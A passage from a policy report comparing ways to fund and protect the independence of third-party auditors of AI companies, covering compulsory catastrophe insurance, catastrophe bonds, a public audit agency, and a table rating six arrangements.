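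Trout (2025) replies in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the law could be designed to avoid these problems. It would require insurance only for catastrophes, encourage a single specialised insurer or a mutual, which its policyholders own, and ban "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they cover. With a single insurer, AI companies could not shop around for the most optimistic price. LawAI adds that an insurer covering most of a market gains from safety work that no single customer would pay for, just as a neighbourhood's fire insurer gains when one fireproof house protects those next door. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, which would probably benefit from an insurance requirement.

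Investors could also take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains. They would put up money and receive regular payments from the AI company, but lose the money if a defined disaster happened. Regulators could require such bonds as a condition of a licence. Trout (2024) instead proposed a government insurance scheme that charges a fee for each large training run, based mainly on its computing power. The fee would be simple to calculate, but careful and careless companies would pay the same for similar runs.

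None of these schemes can cover the worst outcomes, because no insurer, investor or government could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed the economy. An insurer also has no reason to publish what its auditor finds, so the law would have to require publication separately.

### A public agency with its own auditors

A government agency could employ the auditors itself, using money from taxes or an industry levy. The agency would decide which companies to examine. Its officials could demand records, order a company to fix problems and return to check the fixes. Legislators and courts would oversee the agency.

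A national agency on the scale of the middle version of the levy is possible, because the UK already has one. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute gets £66 million a year (about $86 million), and its budget and technical staff are close to what that version would provide. The usual doubt is whether a government can hire enough experts, and Brundage and colleagues argue against relying entirely on governments because they may lack the skills and speed.

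Political control is harder to fix, especially in the United States after the *Slaughter* ruling, but a legal deadline for publishing findings would help. The agency could also do fewer audits itself and spend more time rechecking private ones. Private auditors could then still publish if politicians silenced the agency. However, the agency would need enough experts to spot the private auditors' mistakes.

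### How the six compare

| Arrangement | Money | Expertise | Access | Financial independence | Editorial independence | Political independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private profession with overseer | Good; fees grow with demand | Good, if accreditation tests the right skills | By contract, unless a law grants it | Weak while the company pays | Fair; standard terms and arbitration | Fair; governments approve the standards |
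| Pooled fund | Good if compulsory | Fair; can pay for training | None of its own | Good | Depends on the access contract | Good if a nonprofit runs it |
| Assigned auditors | Good, with a set fee | Limited by a short list | Good if a law grants it | Good | Good if the company can't veto reports | Weak if officials control the list |
| Licensed verifiers | Good; companies must pay | Good; private salaries | Depends on the licensing law | Weak; the company chooses and pays | Fair; a lenient verifier risks its licence | Fair; officials can withdraw licences |
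| Compulsory insurance | Good; premiums pay for audits | Weak at first | Good; no access, no cover | Good, unless the company owns the insurer | Weak; findings may stay private | Good with private insurers |
| Public agency | Depends on legislators | Fair; pay is often low | Good, with legal powers | Good | Depends on a right to publish | Weak |

A legislature could combine several of these arrangements. For instance, an accreditation body could assign auditors at random, a levy could pay them, and a separate law could give them access. But if one agency collected the money, kept the list of auditors and enforced access, a hostile minister could cut off all three at once. Dividing these jobs among several bodies would reduce that risk, though an AI company might then exploit disagreements between them to delay an audit.
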